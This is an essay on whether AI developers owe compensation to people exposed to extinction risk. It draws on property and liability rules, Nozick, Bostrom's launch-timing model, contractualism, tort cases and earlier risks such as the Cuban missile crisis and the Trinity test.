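Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguished several ways the law can protect an *entitlement*, such as a right to own land or breathe clean air. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a *liability rule*, someone else may take or destroy it if they pay a value set by a court or another public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. Both rules can protect the same house. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, but a government can take it by eminent domain and pay its assessed value.

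Paying people their reservation price after exposing them to a risk works like a liability rule. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why they should accept so little. Suppose one person would pay up to *n* dollars for the right to do something to another, who would accept *m* dollars or more. If *n* is larger than *m*, any price between the two benefits both people. *Full compensation*, which leaves the second person no worse off than if the first had not acted, is only *m*, so the first person keeps the whole gain. Nozick calls this division unfair and arbitrary. He contrasts full compensation with *market compensation*, the price the two would have agreed on beforehand, which is usually higher.

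This argument, unlike the one for hazard pay, does not require the girl's exposure to be useful to anyone. Nozick considers whether market prices should apply only to things people use in production, with full compensation for mere side effects. He rejects the idea because people also buy and sell places to dump side effects. A landfill owner doesn't help make the goods dumped there, but she can still charge the market price for taking them.

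### Ten people with a veto

Suppose a project would yield 1,000 units and expose ten people to a risk that each would accept for 2 units. Under a liability rule, the developer pays them 20 in total and keeps 980. If each of the ten can veto the project, all eleven people, including the developer, must agree to it. If they divide the 980 left after compensation equally, each gets about 89, so each exposed person ends up with about 91.

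With 8.2 billion people exposed to the risk, the developer would get only about one 8.2-billionth of the gain. If the gain were the reachable stars, each living person would receive between 100 million and 10 billion of them, according to figures from Bostrom and colleagues.

Reservation prices hardly affect this result, because compensating everyone for a 10% risk would take only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. A veto over a one-in-a-million risk would therefore be worth about as much as a veto over a 10% risk. People get a large share because they have the right to refuse, and the risk matters mainly because it gives them something to refuse. If the risk is so high that no payment would be enough, people would not make a bargain, and the veto would keep them safe but not get them a share of cosmic resources.

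The equal division is also an assumption. Rasmusen (2020) notes that the economist John Nash's conditions for a fair split between two bargainers extend to larger groups, but that no model of how such a group actually bargains has become standard. In Rasmusen's simple model, *n* similar players each get 1/*n*, but a more risk-averse player gets less. The same happens in Nash's solution. If two people divide 100 units, and one values every unit equally while the other's benefit grows with the square root of what she gets, she receives about 33. A poor family that cannot risk losing the deal might settle for less than a company that can wait.

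The result also depends on who negotiates. If the ten people appointed one representative who split the 980 equally with the developer, each exposed person would get 51 instead of 91. If a single negotiator represented all humanity, the same equal split would leave half the reachable universe to the developer.

### What unanimity would block

Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the trouble with vetoes using an imaginary tract of land, Guidacres, which has 1,000 owners. Each values her parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn the land into a park. The park would be worth $10 million to the town, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain from a sale. But each owner has a reason to hide her true price and hold out for more of the $2 million difference, and if the owners ask for more than $10,000 each on average,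 the town won't get its park.

Accidents raise the same problem. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if everyone had a property right not to be accidentally injured, people would have to negotiate beforehand with anyone they might injure. Before driving to work, a commuter would need to buy permission from every pedestrian along the route. The cost of negotiating would prevent many worthwhile activities.

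Larger groups make agreement harder still. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's agreement when each person alone knows what the outcome is worth to her. Under mild conditions, the chance that a group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everybody knows the project is worthwhile. Their proof assumes that people's valuations are independent, which is doubtful for AI because people's views of its dangers come partly from the same experts and news reports.

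Some people would refuse whatever a developer offered, even if it had enough stars to meet everyone else's exaggerated demands. If only one person in a billion would refuse, the chance that all 8.2 billion people alive would consent is about 1 in 3,600. So if everyone's consent had been required, most likely nobody would have built advanced AI, and the girl would not have faced the risk or received any stars.

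### Whether the price of holding out is fair

Suppose 999 owners in Guidacres have sold for $8,000 each. The last owner can demand almost $2,008,000 for a parcel no better than the others. She can demand this much because the town needs her signature, not because she gives up more than her neighbours did. The ten people in the example are in a similar position, and an equal division only stops any one of them from taking most of the gain.

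Nozick himself thinks some sellers are not entitled to charge whatever they can get. On his view, a blackmailer may charge only for what he gives up by staying silent, because his victim would be no worse off if the blackmailer did not exist. Developers could argue that they too would be no worse off without the girl, so she may charge only for the burden she accepts, which is her reservation price.

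But Nozick treats a seller differently if she has a reason of her own to refuse. Paying a neighbour not to put up an ugly building on his own land is an ordinary exchange if he really wants to build it, but not if he invented the plan only to be paid for dropping it. The girl has an excellent reason to refuse, since she does not want to die, and this seems enough to give her the veto. It is less clear that it entitles her to 91 units, because once someone offers her more than 2, her only remaining reason to refuse is to get a higher price.

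Nozick thinks neighbours who stop a factory from using a dangerous but profitable process do not have to pay for its lost profits. By the same reasoning, AI developers could not demand a share of cosmic resources in return for giving up a dangerous project.

### Consent that nobody gave

Nobody has held these negotiations. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. On Wednesday, nobody can make him sell it for $100 on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. Developers therefore cannot justify endangering the girl by saying that she would have accepted the risk for 2 units.

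The girl's defenders use the imaginary bargain to work out what she is owed because nobody asked her, not to claim that she agreed to the risk. An English court did something similar in *Wrotham Park v. Parkside Homes* (1974). A builder had put up fourteen houses in breach of a covenant that protected a neighbouring estate. The judge would not order their demolition, and the houses had not lowered the estate's value. He awarded the estate's owner 5% of the builder's expected profit of £50,000, as a sum the owner might reasonably have asked for permission, although he accepted that the owner would never have given it.

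If living people received the same 5% of the gain, each of them could still get between 6 million and 600 million stars. But the judge chose 5% because it seemed reasonable to him, and another judge might have chosen 1% or 30%. Nozick thinks that negotiation between the parties is the best way to find the market price, and that any other method would be very inaccurate. For extinction risk, the share that people could have demanded might be anywhere from almost none of the gain to almost all of it.

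### Whether the gain is theirs to divide

In the example, the developer owns the 1,000 units once the project succeeds, so she can promise them to others, but success would not make AI developers the owners of the stars. They and the living could agree to divide all of space between themselves, but this would not entitle them to it, just as two neighbours cannot gain a right to a third neighbour's field by agreeing to divide it. People born later might have claims of their own, and they cannot take part in the negotiations.

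The living could still bargain over what developers do own. If Anthropic's value rose a hundredfold and everyone had a veto, dividing nearly all of that value equally would give each living person about $18,000. That is well over three times what the company's own fund could pay each person, but worth far less than a galaxy.

People with a veto could also demand a treaty that reserved some of the stars for them. But they would still need another reason why those stars should be theirs, because the veto only entitles a person to refuse to have her own life put at risk.

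### Whether extinction risk deserves a veto

The comparison with driving may be unfair to the girl. People could have a veto over one exceptional project and still be free to drive to work, though a veto over every small risk would stop ordinary life. The legal scholar Charles Fried, whose suggestion Nozick discusses, thinks people would agree to a fair exchange of risks much like Hansson's, but only for "normal" risks of death. Most people would not call a 10% risk of human extinction normal.

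The usual reasons for choosing between a property rule and a liability rule conflict here. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a short commentary on Calabresi and Melamed's article, explains that property rules suit cases in which the value is hard to set in advance and negotiating is easy, while liability rules suit the reverse. The value of avoiding extinction is very hard to set, which favors a property rule, but negotiating with everyone alive is infeasible, which favors a liability rule. A liability rule also relies on paying people after the harm, which would be impossible after extinction.

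These are good reasons not to let developers decide alone, but a veto can also harm people. A patient whom advanced AI might have cured could die because one stranger refused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt, acknowledges that it would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities.

Calabresi and Melamed's third option is to make an entitlement *inalienable*, so that its holder may not sell it. One reason they give is that a sale can harm outsiders, for instance when a landowner sells to a polluter. If extinction would wrong future generations, perhaps the living should not be free to sell their consent to it. The girl would then have the strongest possible protection from the risk, but she could not be paid for accepting it.

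### Consent by vote

Campaigners have asked for collective rather than individual consent. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* presented a statement against developing superintelligence before there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' poll found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. The poll suggests that developers would lose a vote held today, but it does not show what people would say if each were offered a share of the gains.

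Land law offers similar compromises. *Land Assembly Districts* (Heller and Hills, 2008) proposes letting neighbours decide together whether to sell their land for a project, so that they can share in its benefits or reject it. *Invited Takings* (Chen) describes a Chinese practice in which owners approve a sale by supermajority at two stages, and the government can then force the minority to sell.

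A majority vote removes the holdout problem, but it can also remove most of what people would gain. If the developer needs only six of the ten votes and can buy them separately, it can replace anyone who asks for 50 units with someone who asks for 3. Competition pushes the payment per vote down towards 2 units, and the other four people may bear the risk and receive nothing. Requiring the developer to make everyone the same offer prevents this.

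| How people consent | Each exposed person gets | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No consent, liability rule | 2 | 980 |
| Majority, votes bought separately | just over 2 for six people, nothing for four | about 988 |
| One negotiator for all ten, equal split | 51 | 490 |
| Ten vetoes, equal split | about 91 | about 89 |

The voting rule can change the offer as well as the decision. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) analyses a proposer who chooses between a generous offer and a mean one that is more likely to fail. Earlier work had found that large groups tend to decide correctly by majority and to make mistakes under unanimity. But a proposer who needs nine votes out of ten probably has to offer more than one who needs six, so a supermajority rule could preserve some of the bargaining power that voters lose under a simple majority.

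Votes also don't measure how much each person has to lose. Suppose six of the ten would accept the risk for 2 units each and the other four would need 300 each. An offer of 51 units each passes by six votes to four, although fully compensating everyone would take 1,212 units and the project yields only 1,000. Merrill (2010), in *Direct Voting by Property Owners*, recommends such votes where the stakes are high and similar for all voters and the effects on outsiders are small. Extinction risk meets the first condition fairly well, since everyone would die, but not the second if future generations count as outsiders.

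Even if 95% of people voted to accept an offer, about 410 million would face a risk they had voted against. For them, the vote would work like a liability rule, except that other voters, rather than a court, would set the compensation. Still, they would have had a say and would get the same share as everyone else.

Governments are more likely than individuals to get a vote. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips that run only under rules approved by several parties. It suggests that giving each party a veto over AI development could be justified, because the consequences are global and potentially existential. But it also says that major states would probably not accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. Azerbaijan might not get a veto, and the girl would probably be too young to vote even in a worldwide referendum.

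## Whether survivors are already paid by the transition's benefits

Suppose the transition goes well, and the girl in Azerbaijan grows up in a world where doctors can cure almost every disease, her income is a hundred times her parents', and she can expect to live for centuries. If she then asked for compensation for the danger, AI developers could answer that the benefits she had already received far outweighed the risk she had borne. According to this *offset argument*, bearing extinction risk can entitle people to compensation, but the benefits of a successful transition provide it. If the argument is right, survivors have no further claim to cosmic resources.

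The benefits would not have to be enormous to compensate survivors. By the earlier estimate of reservation prices, an average American with logarithmic utility would need about twice her present consumption to make up for a 10% risk. A much longer life could easily be worth more than that.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues in detail that living people stand to gain from superintelligence. He asks when to launch it rather than what developers owe, and counts only the interests of people who already exist. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, so he thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

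In his simplest model, the average living person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, a person can expect to live another (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years with the launch and 40 without it. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as *p* is below about 97%.

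The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom gives the first three figures below, and the other three follow from his equations.

| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years | 33.3% |
| 1,400 years, future years discounted by 3% a year | about 44% |
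| The same, each year twice as good | about 72% |
| The same, with extra life gradually losing value | about 61% |

Discounting matters so much because it reduces the value of distant years. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years now, while the 40 years are worth about 18.

Bostrom then assumes that developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay without discounting is about eight months. After that, waiting loses more life to ordinary deaths than it saves by making the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50%, under the assumptions in the last row of the table, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the launch still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. In a more elaborate version of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, and the best policy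 is often to pause at that stage for some months or a few years.

His results leave out future generations and more exotic considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He also sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country, or the developers, will gain more than others. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

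### Criticisms and replies

Readers on the online forum LessWrong criticised *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at length, and Bostrom replied to several of them. Jan Kulveit objected that people care about things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the world's survival. He also thought the surgery comparison ignored the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final choice, and that an analysis of the odds can inform whoever decides. He added that although concern for one's children favours a later launch, concern for one's parents favours an earlier one.

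Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought it made little sense to base such a decision on a view that gives no weight to future people. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to work out each part's implications separately.

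Another reader calculated how much longer the delay would be if living people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and living people can still expect about 1,000 years of life. Similarly, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. An individual who waits might die of ordinary causes in any given year, while humanity as a whole survives those deaths.

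One critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the "probability of doom" to mean the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the simplest model would also favour killing 97% of people for certain if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling every risk that raises it acceptable would be misleading. He also thought deliberately killing people chosen by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

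The footnote exposes a problem for the offset argument in particular. That argument has to work for each claimant separately, and a rise in the average does not compensate people who die or get nothing.

### Justifying the risk to each person

*Contractualists*, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think people should act only in ways they could justify to each person affected. They compare individuals' objections one at a time, so small gains to a million people cannot together outweigh one person's death. This seems to rule out most risky activities, because they usually kill someone.

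Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, avoids this by judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and the government can produce only one of two vaccines. The first is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying. If the government chooses the second, about 1,000 children will die, and judged by the outcome, each of them has a much stronger objection than a child left with a paralysed leg would have to the first. But before anyone knows who will die, the second vaccine gives every child better prospects. Frick thinks the government can therefore justify the second vaccine to each child.

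Developers could say the same to the girl. If a transition with a 10% extinction risk improves her prospects overall, they can justify the risk to her given her present situation, and it is hard to see what compensation would be for. McCarthy's comparison with the neighbour's medicine suggests that a justified act can still require compensation, but in that example the neighbour gets nothing from the use of her medicine until someone replaces it.

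Frick adds a condition that could matter for AI. Suppose a state holds a lottery to choose people for fatal medical experiments that save more people than they kill. The scheme improves everyone's chance of survival before the draw, but researchers then have to kill a particular person, and they cannot justify that to her. Frick therefore requires people to be able to justify each step when they take it. If a company finds just before a launch that its system is far more dangerous than expected, it cannot justify the launch by pointing to the good prospects the girl had when the project began.

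Rüger argues that contractualists should reject Frick's version and adopt an amended view that looks at outcomes. On such a view, extinction is even harder to justify than the deaths of the 1,000 children, because it would leave no healthy survivors whose gains could be set against the losses. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* deals with routine activities that are socially risky but beneficial. Someone who loses from a routine risk may have gained from it many times before, as most drivers have. The AI transition happens once, so someone who loses from it cannot count on earlier or later rounds to make up for the loss.

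Frick's approach, like Hansson's view, gives compensation a role in justifying risk. If the girl would otherwise gain nothing from the transition, a credible promise of income or medical care, made while she is still in danger, could make the risk justifiable to her.

### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a case in which a person ends up better off and still has a complaint. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortable and whom he can neither visit nor contact. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care to avoid people but knowing that he might hit someone. Most of the islanders are delighted, but one cube breaks a man's arm.

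The injured man admits he is better off with the gold and the broken arm than with neither. But he doubts he would have agreed to the risk if asked, and Shiffrin thinks he has a legitimate complaint. It seems the donor should at least apologise and pay for his treatment. The donor cannot answer the complaint by citing the gold, since the other islanders received the same gold without being injured.

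Shiffrin thinks someone may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from a greater harm, even though he cannot consent. She thinks it is much harder to justify injuring well-off people without their consent merely to make them better off.

Bostrom presents AI as a rescue by comparing it to surgery, and for a woman dying of cancer it could be one. The girl is healthy and has perhaps 65 years ahead of her, so for now the transition offers her something closer to the gold in Shiffrin's example. Whether curing her old age would eventually count as a rescue depends on whether a death at 75 that nobody could yet prevent is a harm in Shiffrin's sense or only the absence of a very great benefit.

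Shiffrin's case shows that a net benefit does not cancel a complaint about an injury. But anyone who survives the transition unharmed is like an islander whom the gold missed, and this difference also helps the developers. An uninjured islander with a $5 million cube needs a further argument that the near miss wronged him, and even if he has one, it would be odd for him to demand a second cube.

### When courts count a benefit

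American courts have decided similar questions. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon had permission to operate on a woman's right ear. While she was unconscious, he decided that her left ear needed surgery more and operated on it instead. Minnesota's Supreme Court held that even a skilful operation without her consent could be a battery, but that a jury should take its benefits into account when setting damages, which could reduce what the surgeon owed.

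The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, allows such a reduction only if the benefit is to the same interest that the wrongdoer harmed, and only to the extent that it is fair. A newspaper that libels a novelist cannot pay her less because the scandal sold more of her books. By this standard, developers could count the extra years of life that AI gives the girl against what they owe her, since the extinction risk threatened her life, but they would have more trouble counting her higher income.

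Under a related rule in many American states, a government that takes part of someone's land for a road may pay the owner less if the road gives the remaining land a special advantage, but not because land prices have risen throughout the area. The neighbours enjoy the same rise and have kept all their land. People born after the transition will also enjoy its medicine and wealth without having faced its dangers, so the girl receives nothing extra for having faced them. This matters if fairness requires that those who bore a burden end up with more than those who did not, but not if compensation only has to leave her no worse off.

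Benefits also count as compensation only if they come from whoever owes it. Much of what the girl gains may come from hospitals, governments and inventors who never endangered her. If a company that did endanger her sells her a cure at the market price, she has paid for it, so the company can hardly count the cure's full value as compensation.

### Compared with what

Whether the transition benefits the girl depends on the baseline. Suppose that she is ten and has 65 years left without advanced AI, and that a successful transition would give her another 1,400. A transition now has a 20% risk of extinction. If safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year, waiting ten years would bring it down to 7%. She has about a 1% chance of dying from other causes while she waits.

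The table shows her expected years of life in each case. It also shows them for Bostrom's average person, who has a 22% chance of dying during the ten years, and for an 80-year-old, who has a 60% chance.

| Person | No advanced AI | Transition now | Transition in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl | 65 | 1,120 | about 1,300 |
| Average living person | 40 | 1,120 | about 1,020 |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 1,120 | about 530 |

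A transition now gives the girl 1,055 more years than she would have with no advanced AI, but about 180 fewer than she would have with the slower transition. The average person and the 80-year-old gain in both comparisons, because they are more likely to die while waiting. So it is mainly the young who have a complaint about haste. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

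A drunk surgeon who saves a patient's life cannot answer her complaint by saying she would have died without an operation. He should have operated sober, and she faced more danger because he didn't. If developers had a duty to go more slowly or take some other precaution, the natural baseline is what would have happened if they had done so. Using a world without AI as the baseline would excuse almost any carelessness. A company that skipped a free safety test, and so launched with a 20% risk instead of 1%, would still have improved the girl's prospects more than sixteenfold.

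However, the slower path has to be both possible and safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower total risk only if AI risk is high compared with all other existential risks. Superintelligence could help against dangers such as engineered diseases, and people remain exposed to those dangers while they wait. In the girl's case, waiting would lose its advantage if other catastrophes had about a 14% chance of killing her during the ten years. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive AI development into secret or military programmes.

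Progress in ordinary medicine would also change the first column. Some of Bostrom's critics argued that he gave too little attention to longevity research and *cryonics*, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress in either would make a longer wait worthwhile, but noted that few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. If the girl could have lived for centuries without superintelligence, developers could claim much less credit for her long life.

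Even on the slower baseline, the shortfall is moderate. The girl's prospects would be equal under the fast and slow transitions if surviving the fast one were worth 1,625 years to her instead of 1,400, or about 16% more. That difference could justify real compensation on top of the general benefits, but nothing close to a galaxy unless she already had a claim to several.

### People whom the benefits miss

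In Bostrom's models, mortality falls as soon as a launch succeeds. But new treatments would need trials, factories and distribution. If that took five years and people kept dying at today's rate, about 310 million people would survive the extinction risk but die before the treatments arrived, so developers could not claim to have compensated them with longer lives.

Unlike the survivors, a man who dies of a stroke a year before the launch gets none of its benefits, but the launch could not have killed him either. He has a claim only for whatever danger earlier AI systems posed while he was alive. Only money paid during the dangerous years could have helped him or the 310 million.

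Others may survive and receive very little. One reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise by about four hours, and the highest risk worth taking to raise that average would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. For everyone except the billionaires, no risk would be worth taking. Another reader feared that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, in which case survival would not be compensation and for some might be worse than death.

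If the girl lives in a country that the new wealth never reaches, the offset argument does not weaken her claim. But she would then lack a clinic and a decent income, which developers or governments could provide without dividing up cosmic resources. Once she had both, the argument would apply to her as it does to everyone else.

Some people would not want what the transition offers, and they do not have to accept it as payment, just as a teetotaller who is owed $500 does not have to accept $500 worth of whisky. A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that many religious and conservative people find the idea of biological immortality repellent. Someone with 40 years left who wanted no more than that would gain only if those years became better. She could rationally accept a risk of up to 50% if they became twice as good, but no risk at all if they didn't improve.

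Bostrom doubts that many people would feel this way once old age no longer meant illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their answers suggest that people value life in old age more than the young expect. But the study doesn't establish what is owed to a woman who, after thinking about it, still wants to die at 85 and would have preferred that nobody risk her remaining years. Cosmic resources would be of little use to her, though she might accept the money from selling them.

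## Other generations that bore or will bear extinction risk

The girl in Azerbaijan may not be the first in her family whom strangers exposed to a risk of extinction. Suppose her grandmother was seven and living in the same village, then part of the Soviet Union, in October 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Nobody asked her whether she accepted the risk, and she could not have avoided it. If the girl has a claim to cosmic resources because of the AI transition, it is hard to see why her grandmother, or people who face new dangers in 2300, should have none.

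### The Cuban missile crisis

President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war at "between 1 in 3 and even", and Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* says that nothing learned since has lowered that estimate. Americans who favoured an invasion did not know that, besides the missiles, the Soviet Union had 100 short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba, which the local commander could have fired without further codes or orders from Moscow.

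Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes another way the Cuban Missile Crisis could have gone nuclear. American destroyers attacked a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain reportedly gave orders to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable guess for the chance that the crew would have used it.

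Hellman puts the risk of a major nuclear war at roughly 1% a year. Over the 66 years from 1955, which he takes as the start of nuclear deterrence, that adds up to an almost even chance of at least one such war. He thinks the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of the whole period's risk.

These are the odds of war, and whether a war could have killed everyone is a separate question. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 3,000, and a nuclear exchange would have endangered people far beyond the two countries.

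### The Trinity test

Seventeen years earlier, before the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, some physicists on the bomb project worried that the heat might cause extinction more directly, by starting a fusion reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", as Science Musings (1992) quotes him. Hans Bethe and others then redid the calculations and found that the atmosphere could not ignite.

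According to Nautilus, which cites a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that Compton stayed afraid because he had not seen Bethe's calculations or the better ones that Emil Konopinski made later. Bethe also recalls that Enrico Fermi tried to relieve the tension before the test by offering bets on whether the air would catch fire. A Los Alamos report quoted in *forestalling atmospheric ignition* concluded that no self-sustaining chain of reactions was "likely to be started" at any temperature.

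Three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, not an estimate of the actual risk. Even so, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk that size means about 7,000 expected deaths. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* suggests that ordinary people would presumably have refused even a very small chance of destroying the world. Nobody asked them, and *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) says that, as far as anyone knows, nobody told the president about the risk.

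If only objective risk can support a claim, the people of 1945 have no claim, because the physics made it impossible for a nuclear bomb to ignite the atmosphere. If risk depends on the evidence at the time, they bore a small risk until someone had done the calculations well enough. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a calculation like Compton's before releasing very powerful systems. His own calculation gave a 90% probability of an existential threat, according to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025).

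### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord calls the present period of danger "the Precipice" and dates it from the invention of nuclear weapons, according to University of Oxford's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*. His book *The Precipice* (2020) gives these estimates for the following hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
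| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Total, with other human-made risks | 1 in 6 |

The numbers are his own judgements, which he intends to be right only to an order of magnitude. They cover every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He reached his 10% figure for AI by combining a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. He told Wiblin and colleagues that 2% would not be very different from 10%. In his total, he assumes that people will respond to the dangers, and he would put it at 1 in 3 without a greater effort.

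Ord estimated the risk from nuclear war by multiplying a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Carl Sagan thought nuclear winter, in which soot darkens and cools the planet, could kill everyone, but the people now studying it do not suggest that it would. New Zealand, for example, could probably keep an industrial society going. Ord worries more about undiscovered effects, since nobody suggested nuclear winter until 38 years into the nuclear era. In his 2024 update, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judges that nuclear risk has risen and climate risk has fallen, but he still knows of no scientific pathway from the arsenals of 2024 to human extinction.

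If the 2% estimate also held for a war in 1962, Kennedy's odds would imply a risk of 0.7 to 1% from the missile crisis alone. Hellman's rate would imply about 1.3% over 66 years. Both results come from multiplying one guess by another, and both include disasters that some people would survive. 1% is therefore a generous round figure for the Cold War generation's extinction risk.

### A division by risk

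If people divided all the reachable stars in proportion to the extinction risk each generation bore, adding up the probabilities would make the shares depend on where one generation ends and the next begins. Two successive 5% risks count as 10% if they fall on two generations, but as 9.75% if they fall on one. Using *cumulative hazard* instead, defined as −ln(1 − *p*) for a risk *p*, avoids this. Each 5% risk has a hazard of 0.0513, and the combined 9.75% risk has exactly twice that.

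The table uses assumed extinction risks of 1% for the Cold War generation, 10% for the AI generation, and 0.1% for each of a hundred later generations. The last two columns count individual people, with 3.1 billion in the Cold War generation and 8.2 billion in the AI generation.

| Who bears the risk | Total hazard | Share by generation | Share by heads, later generations of 10 billion | Share by heads, later generations of 1 trillion |
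|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold War generation | 0.010 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| AI generation | 0.105 | 49% | 45.6% | 0.9% |
| A hundred later generations | 0.100 | 46% | 52.8% | 99.1% |

Dividing the stars by person rather than by generation seems right, because the claims belong to people. Otherwise a member of a small generation would get more than a member of a large one for bearing the same risk. The girl would then get about ten times as much as someone who lived only through the Cold War, and about a hundred times as much as someone in a later generation. But if each later generation has a trillion people, her share falls to between 1 million and 100 million stars, using Bostrom and colleagues' range. That is less than a hundredth of what she would get if only living people shared the stars.

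The result also depends heavily on how long later risks continue. With a thousand later generations instead of a hundred, the AI generation's share, unweighted by population, drops from 49% to 9%. Ord thinks that risks as high as today's could last only a handful of centuries, because humanity would either fail or bring them under control. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. A risk of 0.1% per generation could continue much longer, since humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred generations of it.

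Dividing everything in this way can also give people enormous rewards for bearing trivial risks. If the people of 1945 bore a risk of three in a million, the head-count method with later generations of 10 billion would give each of them about 1,600 stars on the lowest estimate. That is far more than anyone would need to make up for so small a risk. Like any proportional rule, the method determines relative shares but not how large the total should be.

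### Whether the AI generation is a special case

A defender of the girl's claim might accept that other people bore extinction risk but argue that the AI transition is different, partly because its risk is larger. A tenfold risk is a reason to give the girl a larger share, but not to give the grandmother nothing. By Ord's estimates, people exposed to engineered pandemics this century would have about a third as strong a claim as those exposed to AI.

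People have also imposed much larger risks of death than 10%. Wiblin and colleagues note that European diseases may have killed as much as 90% of the population of the Americas after 1492. A 90% risk has a hazard of 2.3, about 22 times that of the AI generation. This was not a risk of human extinction, because the rest of humanity was safe, but a person's death is no less of a loss to her because people on another continent survive.

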